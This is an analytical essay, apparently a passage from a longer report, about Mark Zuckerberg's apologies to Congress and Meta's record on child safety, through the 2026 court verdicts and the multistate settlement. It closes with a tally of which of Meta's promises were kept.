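That day, Hawley's office published its own account, *Hawley Forces Zuckerberg to Apologize to Families of Child Exploitation Victims* (2024). "Forces" is fairly accurate, though it is a politician's choice of word. Zuckerberg's opening statement expressed sympathy for families who had "lived through some terrible things", but he did not say he was sorry until Hawley asked him to.

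### Sorry for what they had gone through

Zuckerberg's apology expressed sympathy without admitting fault. He was sorry for what the families had gone through, but he did not connect it with anything Meta had done. When Hawley asked him directly about personal responsibility, he talked about tools, whereas in 2018 he had told senators that Facebook's failure was his own mistake.

Both before and after the apology, Zuckerberg denied that Meta's products were to blame. He said in his opening statement that research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. When Senator John Kennedy later asked him to agree that Instagram harmed them, he replied, "I disagree with that." He told Senator Jon Ossoff that he believed his platform was safe for children. He came closest to admitting fault over some posts that offered teenagers for sex, which Senator Marsha Blackburn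 said Meta had removed only after a congressional aide complained. "It may be that in this case we made a mistake," he said.

Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, went a little further. When a senator asked what he would say to parents whose children had bought drugs through Snapchat, he said he was "so sorry that we have not been able to prevent these tragedies". He did not accept that Snap had caused the deaths either, but he did apologise for something his company had failed to do.

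Zuckerberg had reason to be careful, because hundreds of parents and 42 states were already suing Meta, and their lawyers could have quoted any admission in court. He may also have believed what he said about the research. He cited a National Academies report that reviewed more than 300 studies and did not find that social media changed adolescents' mental health "at the population level". He also said that Meta had asked teenagers about 12 or 15 kinds of problem in its own survey, and that on all but one, more said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

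This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Instagram makes teenagers in general unhappier. But as Senator Chris Coons told him, a finding about the whole population does not show what happened to the children of the families at the hearing. If an app helps many teenagers slightly and harms a few severely, the average may not change.

Many of the families had also come about harms that studies of average mental health don't address. Senator Lindsey Graham described how a gang posing as a girl on Instagram obtained intimate photographs from a state legislator's son and demanded money, and how the boy killed himself when the demands continued. Those studies can't show whether Instagram should have stopped the gang from reaching him, so Zuckerberg could have apologised for failures of that sort without conceding anything about the science.

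### What he declined to promise

Zuckerberg announced no new fix at the hearing. He instead cited more than 30 tools that Meta had built over eight years for parents and teenagers, about 40,000 people working on safety and security, and more than $20 billion of spending since 2016. Haslett and colleagues note that Meta had recently said it would hide more unsuitable content from teenagers. The committee's chairman, Dick Durbin, said that several of the companies had "coincidentally" improved their protections in the week before their executives had to testify.

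The spending is real, but it measures Meta's effort rather than children's safety. Senator Alex Padilla asked how many young users had a parent who used Meta's supervision tools, and Zuckerberg did not have the number. Spiegel said that about 400,000 of Snap's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If Meta's share was similar, its many parental tools protected very few children.

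Bejar objected instead to Meta's focus on removing posts that broke its rules. In his years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported involved no broken rule, so even perfect enforcement would have missed most of what upset them.

Senators offered Zuckerberg several chances to commit himself to something that people could check.

| What a senator asked him to do | His answer |
|---|---|
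| Pay into a fund for victims (Hawley) | His job was to make good tools |
| Publish the number of teenagers who receive unwanted sexual advances, alongside Meta's quarterly earnings (Hirono) | Meta already issued a separate quarterly report |
| Support the Kids Online Safety Act (Blumenthal) | He agreed with its basic spirit but would debate how to carry it out |
| Say within five days how often Instagram had warned users that their search results might contain child sexual abuse (Cruz) | He would personally look into it |
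| Support a bill to make platforms disclose more data (Coons) | Silence, from him and the other four |

Some of these were awkward to accept on the spot, because an executive may have good objections to a bill, and a personal compensation fund might have looked like an admission of liability.

Senator Mazie Hirono's request, which she took from Bejar, was the best of them. It would have given Meta's staff a number to reduce, and regulators can punish a company that misleads its investors, as the SEC had punished Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. Zuckerberg replied that Meta already reported publicly, which only partly answered her. Under questioning from Coons, he conceded that for suicide and self-harm material, Meta's reports gave a percentage rather than the total amount or the number of views. None of these measures shows how many teenagers have received sexual advances from strangers.

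Zuckerberg did propose one law of his own, which would require app stores to check ages and get a parent's approval for downloads. This would spare parents from having to prove who they are to every app. It would also put most of the work on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores.

### Corporate problems and political problems

In September 2024, Zuckerberg explained why he had changed his mind about apologising, at a live recording of the podcast Acquired before about 6,000 people. Ben Gilbert, one of the hosts, asked him which criticism of the company he considered the most legitimate. Zuckerberg said there were many, then talked about the "20-year mistake" of having accepted too much blame.

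His argument depends on distinguishing ordinary corporate problems from political ones. He thinks a company with a corporate problem should take responsibility for all of it, even if it is only partly at fault, and then fix it, because customers want the problem solved and a generous apology helps everyone move on. In a political problem, he thinks, critics who mainly want someone to blame will respond to an admission by trying to "kick you for more stuff", so the company should say firmly which faults are its own and which are not.

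The January hearing gives this account some support. Hawley demanded an apology, got one, and within a minute told Zuckerberg that his product was killing people. His office then advertised the apology as a victory. An executive watching could fairly conclude that apologizing does not appease a hostile senator. The public also has an interest in companies not confessing to things they did not do, because if Facebook takes the blame for a social problem it did not cause, lawmakers may stop looking for the real cause.

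Critics' motives don't affect whether they are right. Hawley was plainly performing for the cameras, but he was also quoting Meta's own research. Bejar had raised much the same problem privately, as a former colleague who wanted it fixed, and Zuckerberg did not reply. By Zuckerberg's own account, that was when to take ownership. The issue became more political partly because Meta had not dealt with it while it was still a corporate problem.

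The distinction also leaves Zuckerberg to decide which criticisms are political, and he has an obvious interest in including those that would be expensive to address. He seemed aware of this problem when he told Acquired that a company is "not super credible" when it simply denies an accusation, and that Meta should support more independent research before it is accused. That is a good idea, but outside researchers need Meta's data to study its products properly, and Zuckerberg had stayed silent in January when Coons asked who would support a bill on disclosure.

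Zuckerberg was also less careful about the evidence in September than he had been under oath in January. He told the podcast that years of research had not shown social media to be "correlated with this kind of harm at all". He did not specify the harm, but if he meant harm to teenagers' mental health, the claim conflicted with his testimony. He had told Senator Ossoff that he did not dispute a report by the U.S. Surgeon General, which he took to show correlation but not causation.

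### Newton's reply

Casey Newton, in *Mark Zuckerberg's 20-year mistake*, replied that the apologies had been useful. Newton, who has covered Facebook's crises for years in his newsletter *Platformer*, accepted that words alone count for little, but noted that after 2016 the company had also spent heavily on content moderation and counterterrorism. It had also given $280 million to the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews its decisions about what users may post. He thought the same regret had prompted those investments. Congress had passed no national law to regulate the big technology companies, so it mattered a great deal what their chief executives felt responsible for. He worried that Meta would remain just as powerful but become less sensitive to criticism.

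Newton guessed that Zuckerberg had stopped apologizing because it had gained him so little. Meta was unpopular in both Republican and Democratic states, and in the week of the interview 42 attorneys general had backed a plan for warning labels on social media. Newton also guessed that teenagers' mental health was one of the things Zuckerberg thought Meta had been wrong to accept blame for. That fits what Zuckerberg had told the Senate, although he did not say in the interview which criticisms he rejected.

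Newton is right that the company did more than talk in those years, but it is less clear that the apologies had much to do with it. Bad press, advertisers and the threat of regulation could have produced both the apologies and the spending, and those pressures would remain if Zuckerberg stopped apologising. Clegg's staffing request also failed in 2021, during the period that Newton remembers as one of greater investment. Newton goes too far when he writes that Meta escaped any real accountability over privacy, given the $5 billion penalty and the 20-year order of 2019.

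### Fewer apologies, or better ones

Whether Zuckerberg's apologies tell us more when he makes fewer of them depends on which ones he drops. Suppose critics accuse Meta of 20 faults and it is responsible for ten. If he apologises for all 20, an apology reveals nothing about whether the company was to blame. If he apologises for ten and eight of those are real faults, an apology becomes good evidence that Meta was to blame, and a refusal becomes evidence that it was not. But he might instead drop the apologies that would cost Meta most in court. The remaining apologies could then all be sincere, but they would leave out the worst faults.

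An outsider can tell these policies apart only if Zuckerberg shows which criticisms he accepts and why. Gilbert gave him two chances to do so. The first time, Zuckerberg named his own readiness to take the blame, which Gilbert later called "a regret, not a criticism". Gilbert then asked whether he had a framework for deciding which faults were Meta's. Zuckerberg said he did not want to go over them all again and referred generally to academic research. On this evidence, the new policy offered fewer admissions and no more reason to trust them, although Gilbert acknowledged that a live show is a poor place for a detailed confession.

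Zuckerberg's admissions probably never lacked credibility, either. When a chief executive tells the Senate that something was his own mistake, he is speaking against his own interest, and few people suspect him of making it up. In 2018 Blumenthal complained that nobody could go on trusting Zuckerberg to put things right. Apologising less often doesn't address that complaint, whereas publishing Hirono's figure every quarter would have let people see whether he was putting things right.

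## Child safety at Meta after the hearing

At the Senate hearing, Zuckerberg announced no new fixes. Eight months later, in September 2024, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically put users under 18 into stricter settings. Most of the tools he had listed for the senators worked only if a parent found them and turned them on, and probably very few parents did, judging by Snap's figures. Teen Accounts could reach far more children because the stricter settings applied without a parent having to turn them on.

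### What Teen Accounts changed

A new Teen Account came with these settings:

- The account was private, so strangers could not see its posts.
- Only people the teenager followed or already knew on Instagram could send messages.
- Instagram applied its strictest filter for sensitive content.
- A reminder told the user to leave the app after 60 minutes a day.
- Notifications stayed silent from 10pm to 7am.

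Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings, but 16- and 17-year-olds did not. Meta began extending the accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025. That October it modelled the content filter on film ratings for viewers aged 13 and over, and began requiring the older teenagers to get a parent's permission to opt out of it.

The two settings that dealt with overuse were mild. A teenager could dismiss the reminder and keep using Instagram, and the nighttime setting muted notifications but didn't block the app.

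Zuckerberg's apology probably had little to do with the launch of Teen Accounts, though that doesn't make the accounts less useful. Dozens of states had been suing Meta over children's safety since October 2023, and by August 2026 they had been in settlement talks with the company for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). So Meta was already negotiating with the states when it introduced Teen Accounts, and it could expect a jury to ask what it had done for teenagers.

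### Eight tools out of 47

In September 2025 Arturo Bejar, the former Facebook safety engineer whose email Zuckerberg had not answered, published a test of Instagram's protections called *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. He worked with academics at New York University and Northeastern University and several child-safety groups. They rated 47 tools by setting up test accounts as teenagers and adults and trying to get around each tool as a curious teenager or a predatory adult might.

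| Rating | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or ineffective | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as Meta had described | 8 (17%) |

Some of the failures were basic. Instagram blocked teenagers from searching for "skinny thighs", a phrase popular in posts that encourage eating disorders, but teenagers could get around the block by leaving out the space.

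Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. The company said teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

The testers and Meta could both be right. The testers showed that a determined person could get past most of the tools, but not how often anyone did. Their count also gives a minor tool the same weight as private accounts, which probably protect more children than most of the others combined. Meta's measure is better because it tracks what actually happens to teenagers, but Meta made the measurements itself and outsiders could not check them. At the hearing, Senator Hirono had asked Zuckerberg to publish a figure of this kind every quarter.

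Child-safety experts and some former employees have long called Instagram's teen features little more than window dressing, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). That criticism is too harsh for the private accounts, but it is fair for a search filter that users can get around by leaving out a space.

### Zuckerberg before a jury in Los Angeles

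On 18 February 2026 Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles court, where a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. was suing Meta and Google's YouTube. She blamed an addiction to social media for her depression, self-harm and body dysmorphic disorder, which is obsessive distress about one's appearance. According to The Patriot Post, a conservative website, she attributed the harm to the way the platforms encouraged use rather than to what she saw on them. This was also the safer legal argument, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

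Her lawyer showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set targets for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. In 2024 he had told Congress that Meta did not give its teams such targets. Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to set them but had since changed its approach, and he denied misleading Congress. The two statements are consistent if he was telling the senators only about Meta's practice at the time, though a senator could easily have taken him to mean that Meta had never set such targets.

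On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million. Meta disputed the verdict. The sum is trivial for Meta, but thousands of families have brought similar claims, and lawyers use early verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth.

### What New Mexico proved

A jury in Santa Fe had found against Meta in the same week, in a case brought by New Mexico. The state alleged that Facebook and Instagram did not enforce their minimum age of 13 and made it easy for predators to find and groom children. New Mexico took Meta to trial again later in 2026, in a separate privacy case that ended in a $25 billion judgment.

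After seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law. It concluded that Meta had harmed children's mental health and knew it was doing so, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*), or $5,000 per violation, the most that state law allows.

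These findings are much stronger evidence than Zuckerberg's apology, which admitted no fault. Meta had seven weeks to present its own evidence and challenge the state's, and the jury still concluded that the company had hidden what it knew.

In the trial's second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. On 6 August he ruled that it had, comparing the harm to air pollution, and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million. Of that, $420 million will fund treatment for young people, and the rest will fund services such as screening and prevention over five years.

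His other orders were more modest than the state wanted. Prosecutors had asked for fundamental changes to addictive features, stronger age verification and safer default settings. According to Ortutay and Yu, the judge ordered Meta to:

- display regular notices in its apps that explain its safety features
- keep improving the software that estimates users' ages, and try to develop a model for spotting children under 13 within two years
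- ask for proof of age from users it estimates to be under 13, and treat them as under 13 until they provide it
- set up a way for schools to report pupils who may be too young
- delete the personal information it has collected from children under 13
- report on its progress twice a year

Biedscheid declined to order Meta to check every child's age because a federal privacy law limits what companies may collect from children under 13, even to find out how old they are. He also thought it "inequitable" to impose such checks on Meta but not its competitors. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the order also bans sexualised chatbot conversations with minors and requires stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

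Meta said it would appeal and keep fighting claims that "misrepresent the facts". It also said that it worked hard to keep people safe and had been open about how difficult it is to find and remove "bad actors". In April it had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico. Gioino describes this as a refusal to comply with the court's order, but the judge did not issue that order until August, so Meta must have been objecting to what the state was asking for. The threat is hard to reconcile with the settlement Meta signed four months later, in which it accepted tighter limits on teenagers' use across most of the country.

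New Mexico's two awards totalled $942 million, about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta's shares fell less than half a per cent in after-hours trading on the day of the second award.

### The trial the states did not finish

The states' main lawsuit reached trial on 18 August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. According to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, the states accused Meta of deceiving the public about the risks of its platforms, employing features that make minors use the platforms compulsively, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

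The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already refused to dismiss most of the deception claims. In a ruling that FindLaw reproduces, she wrote that Meta's "alleged yearslong public campaign of deception" fitted readily within the states' laws. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law if so, which means the ruling was not a finding against Meta.

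California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. Bejar testified that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety, designing its products around how often and how long people used them. He said the company makes no money when people are not using its apps. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying on the evening of 25 August and defended Meta's progress on child safety and privacy. Ortutay reports that the jury also expected to hear from Zuckerberg.

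It never did, because the two sides announced a settlement the next morning. The directors in the Delaware case over Cambridge Analytica had also settled before an important witness could testify. But Meta had other good reasons to settle. It had lost two trials in March and had told the court that the penalties in this one could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible.

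Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement that same day, after a hearing where she pressed the lawyers on its details and raised concerns about how Meta had handled confidential legal communications (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The settlement took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

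Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The largest of the child-safety cases therefore established the least about what Meta did.

| Case | Who decided | What they decided | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March 2026 | Jury | Meta was negligent towards one user | $4.2 million (Meta's share) |
| New Mexico, March 2026 | Jury | Meta broke consumer law 75,000 times | $375 million |
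| New Mexico, August 2026 | Judge | Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million |
| Most other states, August 2026 | Nobody; the parties settled | Nothing about the allegations | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Texas, August 2026 | Nobody; the parties settled | Nothing about the allegations | About $1 billion |

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties to the main settlement. New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Texas settled separately on the same day (Smalley, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*, 2026). Florida joined neither settlement, although it had helped lead the states' original investigation. Meta's announcement gives the total as about $18 billion rather than $17 billion, probably because it includes Texas.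 *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank, gives the same figure for the two settlements combined.

### What was new in the settlement

The settlement covers users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram in the participating states and territories, and most of its terms last for ten years. Some terms legally require features Meta already had, while others go well beyond what it had done before.

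| What Meta must now do | What it did before |
|---|---|
| Limit teenagers to two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | Reminded them after 60 minutes |
| Block both apps from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the block | Silenced notifications overnight but left the apps open |
| Silence most notifications from 8am to 3pm on school days | Silenced them only overnight by default |
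| Hide the number of likes by default | Made this optional in 2021, after testing it as a default |
| Let teenagers choose a feed without personalised recommendations as their default | Offered a chronological feed, but not as a lasting default |
| Block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up | Said it already blocked the surgery filters for teenagers |
| Tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy within a year | Estimated ages with its own software, and wanted app stores to check them |
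| Keep teenagers' accounts private by default and limit contact from suspicious adults | Already did this, and promises to "maintain" it |

The time limit and the night block are the biggest changes. Previously, a 15-year-old with a Teen Account who was scrolling through Instagram at 11.50pm on a school night could keep going until three in the morning. Now her feed should close at midnight, and a second account should not help her, because the daily limit also counts time on any other accounts that Meta can link to her. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group and usually one of Meta's harshest critics, called the sleep protections "the most significant injunctive relief yet from Meta".

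Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the school-hours rule. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) explains that this lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family. That is sensible, since a child may need to reach a parent at night. But strangers also use private messages to extort photographs and money from children. Meta has agreed to make it harder for suspicious adults to find and contact teenagers, though it describes this partly as maintaining "current practices".

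The attorneys general slightly overstated what they had achieved. California announced a "ban" on showing teenagers like counts, but according to Calvert a supervising parent can turn the counts back on. It also listed silent notifications from 10pm to 7am among the settlement's achievements, although Teen Accounts had included them since 2024. The states still gained something, because Meta could previously have dropped that setting at any time.

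An earlier lawsuit by Massachusetts alleged that Zuckerberg had opposed one of these restrictions, overruling executives who wanted to ban cosmetic-surgery filters. Meta now cites its block on those filters for teenagers as an existing policy.

Several features that critics blame for compulsive use remain. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed to infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a user never reaches the end (Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Teenagers or their parents can turn off autoplay and personalised recommendations, but both are on by default, which disappointed Fairplay. Meta must also show teenagers a prompt to take a break after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and more prompts when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day, but Fairplay doubted that these would work. The privacy group EPIC regards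 Meta's data collection as the underlying problem and wanted limits on it.

Fairplay's objection to optional settings is strong, because Meta's experience with parental controls suggests that most families will not turn them on. The same reasoning favours the settlement's time limit, night block and hidden likes, which apply by default. A teenager cannot lift the first two alone.

### Knowing who is a teenager

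All these protections depend on Meta knowing a user's age. A 14-year-old who gave a false birthday and is listed as 19 gets no time limit or night block unless the company works out that she is younger. Meta says it will strengthen the software that looks for such accounts. It also wants a law requiring app stores to pass on verified ages, which Zuckerberg supported at the hearing. But Meta must now reach certain accuracy thresholds by August 2027 whether or not such a law passes.

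The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* argues that outsiders must be able to examine how Meta's systems decide who is a child, not just check whether a feature is switched on. That is right, because a night block can work perfectly and still miss many of the children who need it if the systems mistake them for adults.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has the opposite worry. Kate Ruane, who directs its work on free expression, warned that the settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance" and restrict every teenager regardless of need. Meta cannot identify teenage users without also judging the ages of adults. More accurate checks usually require more evidence, such as a face scan or an identity document, so satisfying one group of critics will tend to upset the other.

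### Checking whether Meta complies

Meta must accept an independent auditor to check its promises. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor can question staff and examine internal documents and raw data, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it.

This is better than the outside assessments under the FTC's 2012 order, which relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said. Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, and one that New Mexico did not get from its judge.

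The audit has limits. Bansal and Hendrix note that the recommendations are mostly "non-binding", so the states would have to enforce them. The audit lasts only five years, according to Gioino, although most of Meta's obligations last ten. The states may finally see numbers like the one Hirono wanted, but they apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, complained that parents will therefore be unable to judge how often Instagram puts children in contact with dangerous adults.

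Bejar wanted Meta to have to show that its changes worked, not just that it had made them. "The level of harm … cannot be what Meta says it is," he told Bansal and Hendrix. He asked for independent measurement of what young people experience. Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers see harmful content, but Meta would still do the measuring, with the auditor reviewing its work.

The rule on user reports shows why he is concerned. Meta must give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and respond to 90% of their reports within six hours. An auditor can easily check the response times. But as Bejar told Zuckerberg in 2021, users reported very few of their bad experiences, and Instagram seldom removed what they did report. If that is still true, Meta could answer every report within minutes and leave nearly all the harm unaddressed. A better reporting tool might bring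 in more reports, but the six-hour rule does not require Meta to act on them.

The settlement also bars Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features, which may prove to be one of its most useful terms. If Meta tells parents that a tool blocks messages from strangers and a test like Bejar's shows that it does not, the states can now go back to Gonzalez Rogers instead of starting a new lawsuit. Zuckerberg's description of Meta's efforts as "industry-leading," however, is probably too vague for a court to call false.

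Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had opposed the Beacon settlement, responded to this settlement by accusing Meta of decades of "fake apologies" followed by small penalties, and said the company did not deserve "a presumption of good faith". For at least the first five years, the states do not have to rely on Meta's good faith, because they have an auditor, a judge and a ban on deceptive claims.

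### The part that depends on TikTok and YouTube

Meta has agreed to stricter limits than those it is now introducing, but only if its competitors accept them too. The daily limit would then fall from two hours to one, and the night block would run from 10pm to 7am. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment is also conditional, half of it on YouTube and half on TikTok. For the full amount to be released, both companies must adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each must pay about $5.3 billion itself. Bansal and Hendrix also count Snap among the competitors that must accept equivalent rules.

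A competitor can meet the condition on its conduct by settling with the states, by becoming subject to a law with equivalent rules, or by complying voluntarily and having its compliance verified. The condition can also lapse if a new app has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

Meta argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another", and on the day of the settlement it published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join. If a teenager who reaches her Instagram limit spends the next hour on TikTok, she gains little and Meta loses an hour of advertising to a competitor. Biedscheid had accepted part of this argument when he declined to impose age verification on Meta alone.

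But the night block is valuable even if some teenagers switch to other platforms, because others will go to sleep. Meta has conceded that a nine-hour block and a one-hour limit are workable, but it is withholding them for competitive reasons. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, agreed with the company that voluntary action by one platform is not enough, but asked "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

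The arrangement gives the attorneys general a strong reason to pursue the other two companies. If both accept, the states collect $5.3 billion from each and another $5.3 billion from Meta, a total of nearly $16 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, has already said that "our battle does not end here". Calvert, a free-speech lawyer, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal, meaning that Meta has used a lawsuit against itself to write rules for its competitors. That seems unfair to the states, which got real restrictions on Meta first, but Meta would clearly benefit if its competitors had to accept the same restrictions.

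Calvert also notes an objection that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. But a company can agree to terms that a government could not force on it, which is one reason the states may have got more by settling than some of them could have got from a new law. Haley Hinkle, a lawyer at Fairplay, therefore reads too much into the settlement when she concludes that Meta, by asking a court to approve the terms, has admitted that governments can regulate the design of its platforms.

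### What it costs, and who is still suing

Excluding the conditional part, Meta owes the 47 states and their partners about $11.8 billion over ten years. That is roughly $1.2 billion a year, or about two days of its 2025 revenue. The full $17.1 billion is only 1.17% of the company's market value, but more than 12 times the next-largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*).

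Julie Scelfo, founder of the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, called the amount inadequate compared with what tobacco companies paid. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, warned against making "the perfect … the enemy of the good", since the changes added protections that had not existed the day before. The restrictions could matter more to Meta than the money. James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, said they are "designed to reduce engagement", and Meta's income depends on how much time people spend in its apps.

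The settlement ends only the claims of the states that signed it. The Information's *Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms* reports that lawyers think the settlement is unlikely to help Meta much against other plaintiffs. School districts and thousands of families are still suing, and in late July the families of four teenagers who died by suicide filed a new case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

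The states can spend their money on after-school programmes, mental-health services and other priorities, but the settlement sets up no fund for families. Families who want compensation from Meta still have to win it in court, as K.G.M. did, or negotiate their own settlement.

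## What separated the promises Meta kept from those it did not

Zuckerberg's main apologies concern five scandals. The table compares them by the five questions set out at the start.

| Scandal | Admitted | Promised | Delivered? | Did it last? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed, 2006 | Launching without controls and explaining the feed badly | Controls over what the feeds published | Yes, the same day | Beacon again published activity by default 14 months later | Users |
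| Beacon, 2007 | Sharing by default and reacting slowly | Explicit approval, an off switch, no storage of declined purchases | First two at once; nobody could check the third | Beacon closed in 2009; weaker consent returned in 2011 | Users and partner sites |
| Privacy changes, 2009–11 | Complicated controls, then "a bunch of mistakes" | Simpler controls; later, honesty about privacy | Controls within days | No, according to the Justice Department | Users, then the FTC |
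| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Too narrow a view of its responsibility | An audit of apps and five smaller fixes | Audit no; the rest mostly, some late | One fix partly failed until 2020 | The FTC and the states |
| Child safety, 2024 | Nothing | No new fix | Teen Accounts came eight months later | Too early to tell | Nobody then; a court since August 2026 |

### Counting promises and counting scandals

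In the apologies and the 2011 settlement, the company made 14 promises specific enough to list:

- It kept seven: the News Feed controls (2006); explicit approval and the off switch for Beacon (2007); a way to turn off outside services (2010); and the bounty, the extra safety staff and the labels on political ads (2018).
- It kept three late, in part or only for a while: simpler privacy controls (2010), and the limits on developers' data and the Clear History tool (2018).
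- It broke two: honesty about privacy, which the FTC's order required, and the app audit (2018).
- Outsiders could not fully check two: that Facebook would never reveal such things as whose profiles a user viewed (2006), and that it would not store purchases people had declined to share (2007).

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Facebook settled the Justice Department's case over the order before any court ruled on the allegations, and Meta is appealing the New Mexico judgment on the audit. The bounty counts as kept because Facebook opened it on the day Zuckerberg testified, though CJR reported that it covered only cases involving more than 10,000 users. The simpler controls of 2010 arrived in two days but did not stay simple. Tufekci points out that by March 2018, when Facebook announced it was making its privacy tools easier to find, it had spread them across nearly 20 screens.

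By this count, Facebook kept half its promises outright and broke one in seven, which makes it look fairly reliable. But the count gives a bounty for reporting bad apps the same weight as the audit, Facebook's main attempt to find out who had misused its users' data.

The company looks worse if one counts scandals. Four of the five produced a promise, and the company broke its main promise in two of those four. How often the fault recurred depends on how broadly one defines it. Sharing without proper consent returned in some form after three of the four. Only one recurrence would have been prevented by the promised fix, when Facebook again misled users about what their friends' apps could see.

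Even the total of 14 promises is somewhat arbitrary. The Justice Department alleged five breaches of the 2012 order, and counting them separately would give six broken promises out of 18. The scandal count is the better guide for deciding whether to rely on Meta's next big promise, because it gives the most weight to the promises that mattered most, but it covers only four cases.

### Cost to revenue

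If Meta breaks promises to avoid losing income, we would expect it to keep those that don't threaten that income. In 2018, Tufekci predicted that Facebook would respond to Cambridge Analytica by keeping more data to itself. She called this "no sacrifice", because Facebook makes its money by using that data to target other companies' advertisements. Facebook did then cut the data developers could get. But the history tool, which threatened its own use of data for advertising, took 20 months and did not delete anything.

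But Facebook also kept some expensive promises. Requiring users' explicit approval probably destroyed most of Beacon's commercial value, and 30,000 safety and security workers cost far more than a few new settings. It also deceived people with the Verified Apps badge, which earned it less than $100,000. Cost seems to explain delays and half-measures better than it explains outright breaches.

Zuckerberg is sometimes willing to lose money. He told Acquired that he had expanded Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, knowing that many investors would hate it, and that he might not have been able to persuade them all if he did not control the company. With that control, he could also have paid for a thorough audit of apps. The expense of a promise therefore matters less than whether he wanted to spend the money on it.

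### Ease of checking from outside

Whether outsiders could check a promise best explains whether Meta kept it. For eight of the 14 promises, an ordinary user or a journalist could see whether Facebook had delivered, usually by looking for a button. The other six depended on facts inside the company, such as what data an app received or how many people worked on safety.

| | Kept | Late, partial or lapsed | Broken | Unknown |
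|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could see the result (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders could not (6) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta tended to keep its visible promises partly because people complain when a promised button is missing, but also because those promises were easier to keep. Most required engineers to build one thing, which they could finish in days, whereas a company has to be honest about privacy every day, in every product, for 20 years. The 2010 controls suggest that this difference matters too, because they got worse once the work shifted from building them to maintaining them, even though anyone could see them.

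### Legal force

The FTC's order was the only one of the 14 promises that carried a regulator's penalty, and Facebook broke it. That doesn't show that legal force is useless, because regulators impose orders on companies they already believe have misled people, so a binding promise is less likely to be kept from the outset. Facebook did keep a narrower legal promise when it closed Beacon under the settlement with users.

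Because the order's outside assessors missed the breach, Facebook ran little risk of a fine for years. Once the breach came out, the order allowed the government to demand $5 billion. No such order required the app audit when Zuckerberg promised it, and eight years passed before a state court punished Facebook for misleading people about it. The 2026 settlement on child safety combines penalties with an auditor who can examine raw data. This combination should work better, but the settlement has been in force for only three months.

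### The decision or its communication

In these cases, how much fault Zuckerberg admitted did not predict whether Facebook kept its promises. He conceded most about a product's design in the Beacon letter, and Facebook delivered both of the fixes that users could see. In 2010 he blamed complicated settings, but the fix went further and restored choices that Facebook had taken away. He took the most personal blame in 2018, and Facebook failed to keep its main promise.

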